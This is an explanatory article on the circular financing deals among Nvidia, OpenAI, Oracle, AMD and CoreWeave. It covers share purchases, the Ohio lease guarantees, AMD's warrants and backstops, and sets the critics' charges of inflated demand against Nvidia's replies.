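# Circular financing deals between Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle and AMD, and the objections to them

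## How circular financing works, and Nvidia's deals with OpenAI

In circular financing, a supplier gives money or credit support to a customer that buys the supplier's products, directly or through others. Since 2025 people have used the term mainly for deals in which sellers of AI chips and computing capacity help finance their own buyers. Much of the argument about these deals concerns Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

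Circular financing usually involves four kinds of company. A chipmaker such as Nvidia or AMD sells processors. A cloud company buys the processors, installs them in data centers and rents out the computing capacity. Oracle does this alongside a large software business, while CoreWeave is a neocloud, meaning that its main business is renting out AI computing capacity. An AI developer such as OpenAI rents the capacity to train and run its models, and sells access to them to the public. Lenders finance the data centers and chips, and expect to be repaid from the rent the developer has promised to pay. The sums are very large. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to July 26, 2026, of which $89.0 billion came from data center products.

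The developer's credit is the weak point in this chain. Someone who lends against a twenty-year lease wants a tenant that will still be paying rent in year twenty, and it is hard to judge whether a young company with fast-growing sales and heavy spending will be. Nvidia wrote in an August 2026 blog post, *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, that it is stepping in because the leading AI developers may have plenty of customers and still lack the financing capacity to secure data centers on their own. Nvidia has that capacity, and it also gains when the data center fills up with its chips.

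Vendor financing is an old practice in which a seller uses a loan, investment or guarantee to help a customer pay for its goods, as when a car maker lends to car buyers. Nvidia offers a very ordinary form of it. The company normally expects payment shortly after delivery, but it has given some customers with good credit between 90 days and a year to pay for large orders. The term "circular financing" emphasizes that the money returns to the seller. It also covers cases where the support doesn't pay for a particular purchase, or where the customer gets the chips through a cloud company.

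Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI developer. The developer spends the $10 billion on computing from a cloud company, which spends it on chips from the chipmaker. Ignoring the cloud company's own costs and the cost of making the chips, the chipmaker has its cash back, along with $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of recorded revenue. The chips and the sale are real, but the arrangement bothers people because an outsider can't tell from the revenue figure alone how much of the buying would have happened without the chipmaker's money.

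### Four forms of support

The simplest way for a supplier to finance a customer is to buy shares in it. The customer gets cash without owing interest, and the supplier gets a stake that may rise or fall in value.

A supplier can also give its customer warrants, which are rights to buy the supplier's shares at a set price once stated conditions are met. If that price is close to zero, the warrants amount to a conditional gift of shares. AMD gave OpenAI warrants as part of a deal for AMD's chips. The supplier pays no cash, but its existing shareholders bear the cost because each ends up owning a smaller percentage of the company.

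In a lease guarantee, the supplier promises to cover some or all of the landlord's loss if the customer stops paying. The landlord can then borrow on the supplier's credit as well as the customer's. One type is the residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if an asset or lease is worth less than an agreed minimum. Nvidia chose this type for OpenAI's leases in Ohio.

A supplier may also promise to buy computing capacity that a cloud company fails to sell to anyone else. This is one kind of backstop, a term that also covers promises to pay if the expected customer does not. Nvidia's quarterly report describes its own agreements of this type. A cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to rent computing capacity from it. The cloud company can take back the capacity if it finds a customer willing to pay a better rate, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as others use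 the capacity. These commitments totaled $36 billion on July 26, 2026. CoreWeave also has a backstop from Nvidia.

A supplier that buys shares spends the money upfront, while one that gives a guarantee or a backstop pays only if something goes wrong. Until then, the guarantee or backstop is largely an off-balance-sheet commitment, a future obligation that the company does not record as debt. It therefore makes little sense to add a $30 billion share purchase to a $105 billion guarantee, because the second figure is the most the guarantor might have to pay.

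### The $100 billion letter of intent

On September 22, 2025, Nvidia (2025) and OpenAI (2025) announced a plan for OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Gigawatts here measure the electric power that the equipment can draw, and the companies said 10 gigawatts would mean "millions of GPUs", the processors that do most AI work. Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt went into service. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026 on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of hardware.

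If the steps had been equal, Nvidia would have invested $10 billion per gigawatt. In the August 2026 blog post, Nvidia values one generation of its equipment for a 4.25-gigawatt site at $150 billion to $200 billion, or about $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. By that rough measure, its investment would have equalled about 21% to 28% of OpenAI's spending on Nvidia equipment, though the estimates postdate the plan and may reflect newer, more expensive hardware. OpenAI would have had to find the rest elsewhere, along with the money for buildings and power.

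The two companies had agreed on a letter of intent, a statement of planned terms that usually does not bind the parties to complete the deal. Nvidia had not promised the $100 billion, though much of the reaction assumed it had. In its *Form 10-Q* (2025), the quarterly report it filed that November, Nvidia warned investors that it might never reach a final agreement with OpenAI or complete the investment. Early in 2026, Jensen Huang, who was chief executive until Nvidia announced his resignation that November, said the $100 billion had never been a commitment.

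Nvidia and OpenAI dropped the $100 billion plan and replaced it with a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares. Nvidia's accounts give only a rough indication of how much of this it has paid, because they combine its stakes in private companies into one total. Net additions to those stakes were $31.0 billion in the six months to July 26, 2026, up from $0.9 billion in the same months of 2025, but Nvidia was also investing in other AI companies. On the same date, it had another $25 billion of conditional share purchases still to make in AI developers, companies that finance infrastructure, and other private firms. Whatever the exact timing of the payments, $30 billion is the figure to use for Nvidia's shareholding in OpenAI.

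### The Ohio lease guarantees

Nvidia's next large step was to back OpenAI with its own credit. On August 17, 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it would support a data center campus at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer owned largely by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build, own and operate the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. (Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports a 10-year lease, but Nvidia gives the term as 20 years in both its announcement and its quarterly report.) The full plan is for 8 gigawatts of computing equipment and at least 10 gigawatts of new power generation to run it.

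Nvidia's guarantees cover about the first 4.25 gigawatts, and it can owe at most $105 billion under them in total. It also has the option to support roughly another 3.75 gigawatts. Separately, Nvidia said it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI and SoftBank were already shareholders in SB Energy, having invested $1 billion some months earlier.

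The $105 billion is the signed figure. News reports in July 2026 said Nvidia was considering a guarantee of around $250 billion, but nobody signed one of that size, so it should not be counted among Nvidia's obligations. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, treated the gap as a sign of concern about artificial demand for chips. That may be part of the reason, but Nvidia also signed for only about half of the campus. At the same rate per gigawatt, all 8 gigawatts would come to about $198 billion, so the smaller scope could explain a good part of the difference.

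Nvidia is supporting the "land, power and shell" here, meaning the site, the electricity supply and the building without the computers. Its promise covers only defined portions of the lease and power payments, plus a commitment on residual value. It doesn't cover the chips, which OpenAI, or whoever finances OpenAI, still has to pay for. Nvidia estimates that a single generation of chips for this site costs more than the entire $105 billion.

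Nvidia attached the standard form of the guarantee contract to its quarterly report, with many of the terms blacked out but enough left to follow how it works. According to the opening clauses, the landlord agreed to sign the lease, and an affiliate agreed to sign the power contracts, "if and only if" Nvidia delivered the guarantee. This is fairly direct evidence that the project would not have gone ahead on these terms on OpenAI's credit alone, though it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have found the same capacity somewhere else.

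#### When Nvidia has to pay

There is a guarantee for each stage of the campus, and each generally takes effect when the lease for that stage begins. SB Energy plans nine stages, with the first due in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which begins early in calendar 2028. The guaranteed amount grows as SB Energy finishes each stage and should then fall over that stage's 20-year lease. Nvidia owes nothing for lost value until a building meets a set of conditions for being ready for service. (The contract also defines a payment for a lease that ends before that point, but Nvidia blacked out the details.)

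Once a building is in service, two events can trigger the guarantee. The tenant, an OpenAI affiliate, may become insolvent, or it may still owe money under the lease after every grace period has run out, including one in which Nvidia can pay on its behalf. In both cases, the landlord must also have the right to end the lease and intend to do so. A late payment or a dispute over another lease term isn't enough to trigger the guarantee.

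The landlord then notifies Nvidia, which has a period to check that the conditions hold, and pays certain costs in the meantime. After that Nvidia can choose among several courses:

- take over the lease itself, or name another company to take it over;
- have the landlord look for a replacement tenant;
- have the landlord put the property up for sale;
- let the lease end;
- put off the decision for up to a year, while paying certain costs.

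If Nvidia takes over the lease, it owes no payment for lost value, but it or its nominee becomes the tenant and must meet the tenant's obligations. This could well be the attractive choice if other AI companies are short of computing power, since Nvidia could pass the site to one of them with Nvidia's equipment still inside. Nvidia emphasizes this possibility in its blog post, arguing that its systems are standard enough for another tenant to use.

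#### How much it has to pay

If Nvidia does not take over the lease, it may owe what the contract calls the covered loss amount. The parts that Nvidia blacked out include the formula, the discount rate and the schedule of guaranteed values. Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026) quotes the general method from Nvidia's Form 8-K of August 17, the notice that a listed US company files after a major event. The shortfall is a guaranteed minimum value minus what the landlord can recover from a new tenant or a sale. If the result is negative, Nvidia owes nothing.

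Here is how that plays out with invented round numbers for a single stage of the campus. None of them come from the contract.

| What happens after OpenAI defaults | Guaranteed minimum value | Landlord recovers | Nvidia pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new tenant signs at a lower rent | $10 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| Hardly anyone wants the site | $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |
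| The site sells for a good price | $10 billion | $12 billion | $0 |
| Default comes years later, and a new tenant signs at a low rent | $5 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion |

For a new tenant, "recovers" means the present value of the tenant's future rent, so the contract needs a discount rate. The guaranteed value is smaller in the bottom row because the guarantee shrinks as OpenAI pays down its lease.

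Nvidia may also owe some running costs that build up while the parties resolve the default, and for an individual stage it appears that part of these can be added on top of the limit. But the landlord must use up the tenant's security deposit and any payments from a debt reserve before it asks Nvidia for running costs. While it pursues Nvidia, it must also seek payment from the tenant's insurance and from the tenant's parent company, which has also guaranteed the lease. Whatever it collects from them lowers Nvidia's limit by the same amount, and anything that arrives after Nvidia has paid goes to Nvidia.

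#### OpenAI's duty to reimburse

On paper, any money Nvidia pays under its guarantee is an advance that OpenAI must repay. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) quotes the 8-K, under which OpenAI must "reimburse and indemnify" Nvidia, and notes that Nvidia disclosed the deal under the heading for off-balance-sheet obligations.

The value of OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia depends on why OpenAI stopped paying. If OpenAI ran short of cash for a few months and recovered, Nvidia could expect to get its money back. If OpenAI became insolvent, which is one of the two events that trigger the guarantee, Nvidia would be one creditor among many. The guarantee contract also delays Nvidia's claim on the tenant until the landlord has been paid its covered loss in full. In the top row of the table, Nvidia pays $3 billion. If OpenAI's creditors eventually got 20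 cents on the dollar, Nvidia would recover $0.6 billion and lose $2.4 billion.

#### When the guarantee ends, and what Nvidia gets for it

Each guarantee lasts at most 20 years from the start of its lease. It ends sooner if the tenant ends the lease as its terms allow, or once the covered loss has been paid in full. It also ends if OpenAI reaches a certain credit rating, or if it supplies a bank guarantee, letter of credit or surety bond from an institution with a good enough rating. The required ratings are not public. These terms fit Nvidia's description of the arrangement as a bridge for companies that have outgrown their credit history, since Nvidia's obligation ends if OpenAI becomes a borrower that landlords trust.

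In exchange, the site must use only Nvidia's computing equipment, with limited exceptions, for at least 20 years from the start of the lease. The guarantee might end much earlier if OpenAI's credit improves. A blacked-out passage directly follows the exclusivity clause, so it is hard to tell whether Nvidia would keep its exclusivity after the guarantee ended.

This exclusivity makes the arrangement circular in the sense used here, even though no money has to leave Nvidia for it to work. Nvidia's credit support makes it possible to construct a building that can hold little except Nvidia's products. Nvidia rejects the label, arguing that OpenAI will pay the lease. That is true if all goes well, but the landlord would not have signed without Nvidia's credit support.

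Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees by October 25, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This doesn't show whether the Ohio site is risky, since its first stage is more than a year from opening. Nvidia counts about 12 gigawatts of "existing and planned commitments" by OpenAI to its equipment, which could grow to 16 if Nvidia supports the rest of the Ohio site, and it values the opportunity at roughly $600 billion through 2030. Nvidia does not say how much of the 12 gigawatts OpenAI has ordered and how much it only intends to buy. The $100 billion letter of intent showed that signed orders can differ greatly from intended purchases.

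## OpenAI's deals with Oracle and AMD, and CoreWeave's role

Nvidia's $30 billion share purchase is small next to what OpenAI has agreed to spend on computing. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had signed a contract to buy about $300 billion of computing capacity from Oracle over roughly five years. A month later OpenAI agreed to a plan for 6 gigawatts of processors from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. By then it also had contracts with CoreWeave for up to $22.4 billion. Beyond what it is buying, OpenAI gets nothing from Oracle, but CoreWeave gave it some shares, and AMD may end up giving it shares worth tens of billions of dollars.

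### Oracle has to spend first

The Oracle contract covers about 4.5 gigawatts and, according to the Journal, starts in 2027. OpenAI soon put the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years. Spread evenly, that is $60 billion a year, or about $13 billion a year for each gigawatt. In mid-2025 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year, so the yearly payments to Oracle would be six times its revenue at the time. OpenAI could make those payments only if its sales grew very quickly or investors kept giving it money.

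Oracle could still count the contract immediately in its remaining performance obligations, the revenue a company has under contract but has not yet earned. A company can count a contract there once the customer has made a firm commitment, before building anything or receiving any cash. Oracle reported remaining performance obligations of $455 billion for the quarter that ended in August 2025, up 359% in a year. According to Zacks, Oracle added $317 billion of that in a single quarter. Oracle did not say how much came from each customer, but the OpenAI contract is large enough to account for nearly all of the increase. Oracle's share price rose 36% the day after the announcement.

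As Oracle delivers capacity, it moves the matching amount from its backlog to revenue. But it has to pay for most of the data centers and chips before OpenAI's rent comes in. Nvidia later estimated about $35 billion to $47 billion of equipment per gigawatt, which would put the equipment for 4.5 gigawatts at roughly $160 billion to $210 billion. Covering this cost would take roughly two and a half to three and a half years of rent, leaving aside buildings, power and interest. Oracle can build in stages and use early rent to help buy later chips, so it doesn't need the whole sum at once. But the analyst Holger Mueller said in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years* that Oracle "needs to invest to deliver on the revenue it has under contract".

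The table compares the same quarter in two years, using results from Oracle (2026) and the earlier cash figures from Zacks. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending. The 2026 capital spending figure is the difference between cash from operations and free cash flow.

| | June to August 2025 | June to August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $14.9 billion | $19.3 billion |
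| Cash from operations | $8.1 billion | $23 billion |
| Capital spending | $8.5 billion | about $28 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$0.4 billion | −$5 billion |
| Remaining performance obligations at the end | $455 billion | $664 billion |

The 2026 shortfall would have been larger if some customers had not paid in advance. AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings* gives these prepayments as one reason for the record cash from operations. In its previous quarterly results, Oracle said customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware across its large AI contracts. Such terms greatly reduce the amount Oracle has to borrow. They are probably a poor guide to the OpenAI contract, though, because Oracle linked them to the growth in its backlog between December 2025 and May 2026, months after the OpenAI deal.

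Oracle covers the rest with money from lenders and shareholders. It raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity in the fiscal year to May 2026. It owed about $93 billion before that, so its debt in May 2026 would have been around $136 billion, less any repayments. Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion more in the following year, and by the end of August it had already sold $20 billion of new shares.

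Oracle also has large off-balance-sheet commitments, because it rents many of its data centers from other companies. At the end of November 2025, it had $248 billion in signed leases that had not yet started, nearly all for data centers. Those leases run for 15 to 19 years, about three times as long as OpenAI's contract, so Oracle will need OpenAI to renew or another customer to replace it.

Critics count Oracle's contract with OpenAI as part of a circle because Nvidia buys shares in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, and Oracle pays Nvidia for chips. Oracle itself isn't funding OpenAI. The timing encouraged the critics' reading, since Nvidia announced its plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI less than two weeks after the Journal's report. The full $100 billion would have covered a third of OpenAI's bill from Oracle. The $30 billion investment that replaced it covers a tenth,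 or six months of payments at the average rate, and only if OpenAI spends all of it at Oracle. So the circle exists, but Nvidia's own cash can account for only a small part of the money in it. At first, Oracle has to raise most of what it pays for chips from its own lenders and shareholders.

Oracle's September 2026 results don't mention any change to the OpenAI contract. They also don't name OpenAI, so an outsider can't tell how much of the $664 billion backlog still depends on it. If the backlog includes the full $300 billion contract, OpenAI accounts for about 45% of it. Oracle is at least building quickly. It delivered 850 megawatts of capacity to customers in the quarter those results cover, almost three times as much as in the quarter before.

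### AMD's reward for buying

AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, and OpenAI earns the shares by buying AMD's chips. The contract in AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes the warrant as "an incentive for OpenAI to make substantial purchases of the Company's products".

AMD and OpenAI announced a plan for 6 gigawatts of chips, but OpenAI made a binding commitment to buy only the first gigawatt. The warrant gives it a strong reason to buy the rest. OpenAI can buy the chips itself or have approved third parties, such as cloud companies, buy them.

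The shares vest in batches. The first vests after AMD delivers the first gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and the last can vest only after OpenAI has bought all six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600 for the last batch. Even after a batch vests, OpenAI must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can claim the shares. AMD blacked out those conditions and the vesting schedule, so the number of shares tied to each gigawatt is not public. OpenAI loses any shares it has not earned by October 5, 2030, or earlier if AMD ends the supply agreement for cause.

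At $600 a share, the full 160 million shares are worth $96 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for them. It doesn't even need the $1.6 million. The contract has a cashless option under which OpenAI receives

X = Y(A − B) / A

shares, where Y is the number of shares it is claiming, A is the market price and B is the one-cent purchase price. With Y at 160 million and A at $600, X comes to 159,997,333. OpenAI would give up about 2,667 shares instead of paying cash.

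OpenAI gets $96 billion only if it completes every purchase and still holds all the shares when the price is $600. It will make less if it sells the early batches at lower prices, and could make more if the price climbs past $600. On November 3, 2026, AMD's shares closed at about $484. The full warrant would be worth $77 billion at that price, but the last batch couldn't vest.

AMD's management has said the OpenAI deal could bring in "well over $100 billion" over the next few years, according to VectorShift's summary of AMD's third-quarter 2025 results. OpenAI's warrant for 160 million AMD shares would be worth $96 billion only if the share price reached $600, more than triple its level of about $165 just before the deal. At $165, those shares were worth only $26 billion. If the deal brought in $150 billion, a $96 billion warrant would equal 64% of the sales it was meant to encourage, but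 AMD's other shareholders would also have done very well. AMD's roughly 1.64 billion shares were worth about $270 billion before the deal and would be worth nearly $1 trillion at $600. The existing owners would keep about 91% of that after OpenAI took its shares.

AMD's share price rose 24% on the day of the announcement, so OpenAI's promise to buy chips raised the value of the AMD shares it would receive for buying them. Once OpenAI has the shares, it can sell them, subject to some limits, and spend the proceeds on more chips. In this deal, the value comes from AMD's other shareholders and from whoever buys the shares OpenAI sells.

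OpenAI can spend Nvidia's cash investment straight away, whereas it has to find the money for the first gigawatt of AMD chips before it earns any AMD shares. Nvidia also gets a stake in OpenAI, which would lose value if OpenAI did badly. Under the AMD deal, OpenAI gets a stake in its supplier instead. If OpenAI did badly, AMD would lose the expected sales but would not have to hand over shares that OpenAI hadn't earned.

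AMD does invest cash in other customers. James reported in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (2026) that AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In October 2026 AMD also said it would invest $1 billion in Meta, as Dina reported in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (2026). Meta already had a warrant for 160 million AMD shares, on almost the same terms as OpenAI's.

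#### How AMD accounts for the warrant

Giving shares to a customer in return for purchases is in effect a price cut, and AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat it that way for tax, as a "sales discount or allowance". The cost began to appear in AMD's accounts only as deliveries began. According to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026), AMD recorded a $1.1 billion charge for the OpenAI and Meta warrants in the quarter that ended on September 26, 2026, the first time either deal had reduced its reported earnings. The charge, which came to 66 cents a share, involved no cash. AMD excludes it from its adjusted earnings, which were $2.09 a share, compared with official earnings of $1.46.

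AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, and the result depends mainly on its own share price. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) points out that the deals therefore cost AMD more on paper when its shares rise. Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, expects the quarterly revaluations to grow. They could grow a lot, since $1.1 billion is less than 1% of what the 320 million shares under the two warrants would have been worth in early November, roughly $155 billion.

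#### Whether OpenAI has earned any shares yet

None of the shares had vested by September 26, 2026. AMD had planned the first gigawatt for the second half of the year, and it had begun shipping MI450 chips by early November, but the first shipments are far short of a full gigawatt. In July, The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of the new servers would speed up through 2027. AMD has said it will give more detail on the timing of the share issues during 2027. The first vesting therefore looks more likely in 2027 than in 2026.

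On November 16, TensorWave, a neocloud that uses AMD's chips, announced that it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts for six years, as Dina reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). This would be about 8% of the 6 gigawatts in the OpenAI-AMD plan, but the companies have not disclosed whether it counts toward that total. TensorWave had only 35 megawatts installed at the time and expects to pass 450 in early 2028, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026). AMD's venture arm helped lead a $100 million investment in TensorWave in 2025. If the capacity counts, AMD will have helped finance the company that buys the chips while also rewarding OpenAI for the purchase.

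### CoreWeave, between Nvidia and OpenAI

CoreWeave buys its Nvidia chips largely with borrowed money. OpenAI signed three contracts with it in 2025: one for up to $11.9 billion in March, another for up to $4 billion in May, and a $6.5 billion expansion in September. OpenAI pays CoreWeave over several years as it uses the capacity. As part of the first contract, CoreWeave agreed to issue OpenAI $350 million of its shares. That is about 3% of the contract's value, far less generous than AMD's warrant.

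Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave and also invests in it. It owned shares before CoreWeave went public in March 2025, and it ordered another $250 million worth in the offering. In January 2026 it bought $2 billion more, about 23 million shares at $87.20 each. The companies said the investment would help CoreWeave build more than 5 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, and that Nvidia would use its financial strength to help CoreWeave get land, power and buildings. Seven months later, Nvidia gave OpenAI similar help in Ohio, on a much larger scale.

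Nvidia is also CoreWeave's buyer of last resort. In September 2025 it promised to buy any capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell to other customers, under an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion that runs until April 2032. If other customers take all the capacity covered by the order, Nvidia pays nothing.

This promise may have cost Nvidia very little so far. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said its capacity was sold out and that prices for the newest Nvidia chips were "setting new highs". But the promise can help CoreWeave borrow even if Nvidia never has to rent anything under it. CoreWeave usually borrows against specific chips and the customer contracts for them, and repays the lenders from the customers' rent. In July 2025, for example, it arranged a $2.6 billion loan to pay for equipment for OpenAI. Nvidia's promise to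 rent unsold capacity gives some reassurance to lenders who worry about what happens when such a contract ends or the customer can't pay.

CoreWeave is the favorite example of critics of circular financing because Nvidia is its supplier, part-owner and backup customer. But Nvidia's cash pays for only a fraction of what CoreWeave buys. CoreWeave expects capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, and the $2 billion from Nvidia in January would cover about 5% of that. OpenAI's share of CoreWeave's business has probably shrunk. Its three 2025 contracts would have made up as much as 40% of CoreWeave's $55 billion backlog in the autumn of 2025, but they can be no more than 17% of the $132.5 billion backlog a year later.

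CoreWeave is growing fast and losing money. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) gives revenue of $3.66 billion and net interest costs of $846 million for the third quarter of 2026. Interest was larger than the entire loss, so without its debts CoreWeave would have made a small profit from renting out computing, ignoring tax. In the second quarter it lost $626 million on revenue of $2.58 billion, with net interest costs of $640 million, so the loss widened even though revenue grew by more than 40%.

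CoreWeave's interest bill also gives a rough idea of its debt. At the third-quarter rate, it pays about $3.4 billion a year, which implies around $34 billion of debt at an average interest rate of 10%, or $42 billion at 8%. It will need much more money, because it expects only $13 billion to $13.3 billion of revenue in 2026, about a third of what it plans to spend on equipment and buildings. In November it ruled out new unsecured debt for now, as Dina reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026). Its main remaining sources of funding are loans against its chips and contracts, money from customers, and sales of new shares.

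## Do the deals inflate demand?

CoreWeave's sold-out data centers suggest that there is real demand for the chips. But the best argument against circular financing is that an AI developer can use every chip it has and still order far more than its own revenue would support, because a supplier's cash or guarantee makes up the difference. The orders raise the supplier's sales and perhaps its share price, as when AMD's shares jumped 24% on the day of its OpenAI deal. Lenders and other investors then treat the orders as evidence of demand and add money of their own, which makes it even harder for an outsider to tell how much the customers would have bought without the supplier's help.

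### What the critics have said

Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices and is known for predicting Enron's collapse, makes the charge most bluntly. In Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*, he said Nvidia was "putting money into money-losing companies" so that they would order its chips. He thinks it is fair to compare Nvidia with Lucent, which lent to its telecom customers in the dot-com boom. He also warned that customers could cancel orders if they turn out to need less capacity in 2027 or 2028 than they expected.

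Todd Castagno of Morgan Stanley warns that the increasingly "circular" dealings among AI companies can inflate demand and valuations without creating economic value, according to a summary in Quartz. The summary includes no estimate of how much the deals have inflated either.

Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 collapse of the US housing market, has made several charges that press accounts tend to conflate. In November 2025 he accused Nvidia and other AI companies of "suspicious revenue recognition", an accounting charge. That same month he wrote of "catastrophically overbuilt supply and nowhere near enough demand", which could be true even if every company's accounts were accurate.

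Coverage of the dispute often mentions Enron, whose executives committed fraud, but Burry rejected that comparison. "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron. It is clearly Cisco," he wrote, in a reply that Nenni reposted in *Nvidia name-checks Michael Burry in secret memo*. His main comparison is with Cisco, a sound company whose telecom customers bought too much network equipment because they were building far ahead of internet traffic. Burry says less than 5% of US fiber capacity was in operation in the early 2000s.

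By May 2026, Burry had changed his view of demand. In *The Heretic's Guide to AI's Stars Part III* (Burry, 2026), he wrote that Nvidia "is benefitting from strong demand", but from a small group of buyers whose demand is "distorted by a training and benchmarking phase that will not last". On this view, AI developers are buying a lot of computing to build models and compare them with rivals' models, and will need less once competition slows. This argument is more careful than the one he made in November, and harder to refute by pointing to one quarter of strong sales.

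Burry hasn't dropped the circular financing charge, though. In August 2026 he pointed to the Ohio guarantee and said investors were "whistling past the graveyard", according to Benzinga's *Michael Burry Points to Nvidia's $105B OpenAI Guarantee as 'Circular Financing'* (2026). He was still betting against AI stocks. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Rebuts Claims the Ghost of Enron Haunts Its AI Surge* (2025) noted that Chanos had a bet against Nvidia too, so both men stood to gain if other investors came to agree.

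### Nvidia's replies

Nvidia responded to Burry, and to a newsletter that had compared it with Enron, in a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts in November 2025. Zitron's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron* quotes the memo at length. Nvidia wrote that it "does not rely on vendor financing arrangements to grow revenue". It said that customers in typical vendor financing take years to pay, while its own took an average of 53 days. Nvidia also said that it had given only one guarantee, with a maximum cost of $860 million, that its investments were a small fraction of its revenue, and that the startups it backed raised most of their capital from others.

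This is a good answer to the charge of fake sales, because a company that collects its money in under two months probably isn't shipping chips to customers who can't pay. It is a weaker answer to the charge that Nvidia helps customers find the money, and parts of it soon went out of date. Nine months later, Nvidia had signed the Ohio guarantees, whose limit was about 120 times the one in the memo.

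The average payment time had also risen to 60 days by July 2026. Tunguz (2026), in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, warns that a further rise would suggest Nvidia is lending more to buyers who can't fund their own growth. Nvidia says the extra time went to customers with good credit. (Tunguz also writes that the figure had stayed between 43 and 46 days for the previous eight quarters, but Nvidia's memo gives 53 for one of those quarters, so the jump is less unusual than it looks.)

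Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that the company's investments were too small to explain the demand. *英伟达7500亿美元AI交易引争议，“循环融资”风险再受关注* (财联社, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he said Nvidia's money was a small part of what CoreWeave would have to raise, and called the circular financing charge ridiculous. He was right about the size, which was about 5% of CoreWeave's planned capital spending for the year. But a small contribution can still be decisive, just as most home buyers can't get a mortgage without a deposit. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio was decisive without any upfront payment.

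Huang's second argument was that the investments would make money. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held that August, he said his only regret was not having invested more and sooner. Tunguz puts Nvidia's shareholdings in startups and neoclouds that buy its chips at $101 billion. If Nvidia sells these shares at a profit, the investments were not simply hidden discounts to its customers. But a profitable investment can still pay for chip orders that customers would not otherwise have placed.

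He also argued that demand for computing is real and growing. He told analysts that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, need perhaps 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using a model directly. If that is right, it weakens Burry's prediction that demand will fade after a training phase, because agents use computing every time they work for a customer.

Kress responded to the label on the same call. "We know some will call this circular financing," she said. "We see it differently." But she repeated that the leading AI developers have outgrown their credit, conceding the critics' first point, that these companies couldn't get as much computing by themselves. Kress and the critics disagree about whether the developers' growth will justify the help.

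### How large is the support?

In October 2025, when Nvidia still planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* estimated that building 10 gigawatts would cost about $500 billion. Nvidia's investment would have covered a fifth of that. UBS estimated that the first gigawatt would bring Nvidia $35 billion, or up to 13% of the $272 billion in revenue that analysts then expected for 2026. It concluded that circular deals were significant but not overwhelming.

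Nvidia's sales have since grown much faster than those analysts expected. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, after $96.2 billion in the previous quarter. Even if OpenAI spent all the money from the $30 billion share purchase that replaced the $100 billion plan on Nvidia's chips, that would equal only about 14% of the $212 billion total for those two quarters. The $100 billion plan can't explain Nvidia's earlier sales forecasts either. In December 2025, Kress said the company's outlook of roughly $500 billion for its two latest chip generations did not include the next part of the OpenAI agreement, as Fortune (2025) reported.

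These ratios include only the cash Nvidia puts into shares. They leave out the Ohio guarantees, which could lead to $150 billion to $200 billion of equipment sales in a single generation.

The ratios also exclude money that Nvidia helps customers raise from others. In August Kress said that six large investment firms, including Apollo and BlackRock, had agreed to set up financing platforms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. This is a target, and most of the money may never arrive. If it does, it could pay for far more chips than Nvidia's own investments.

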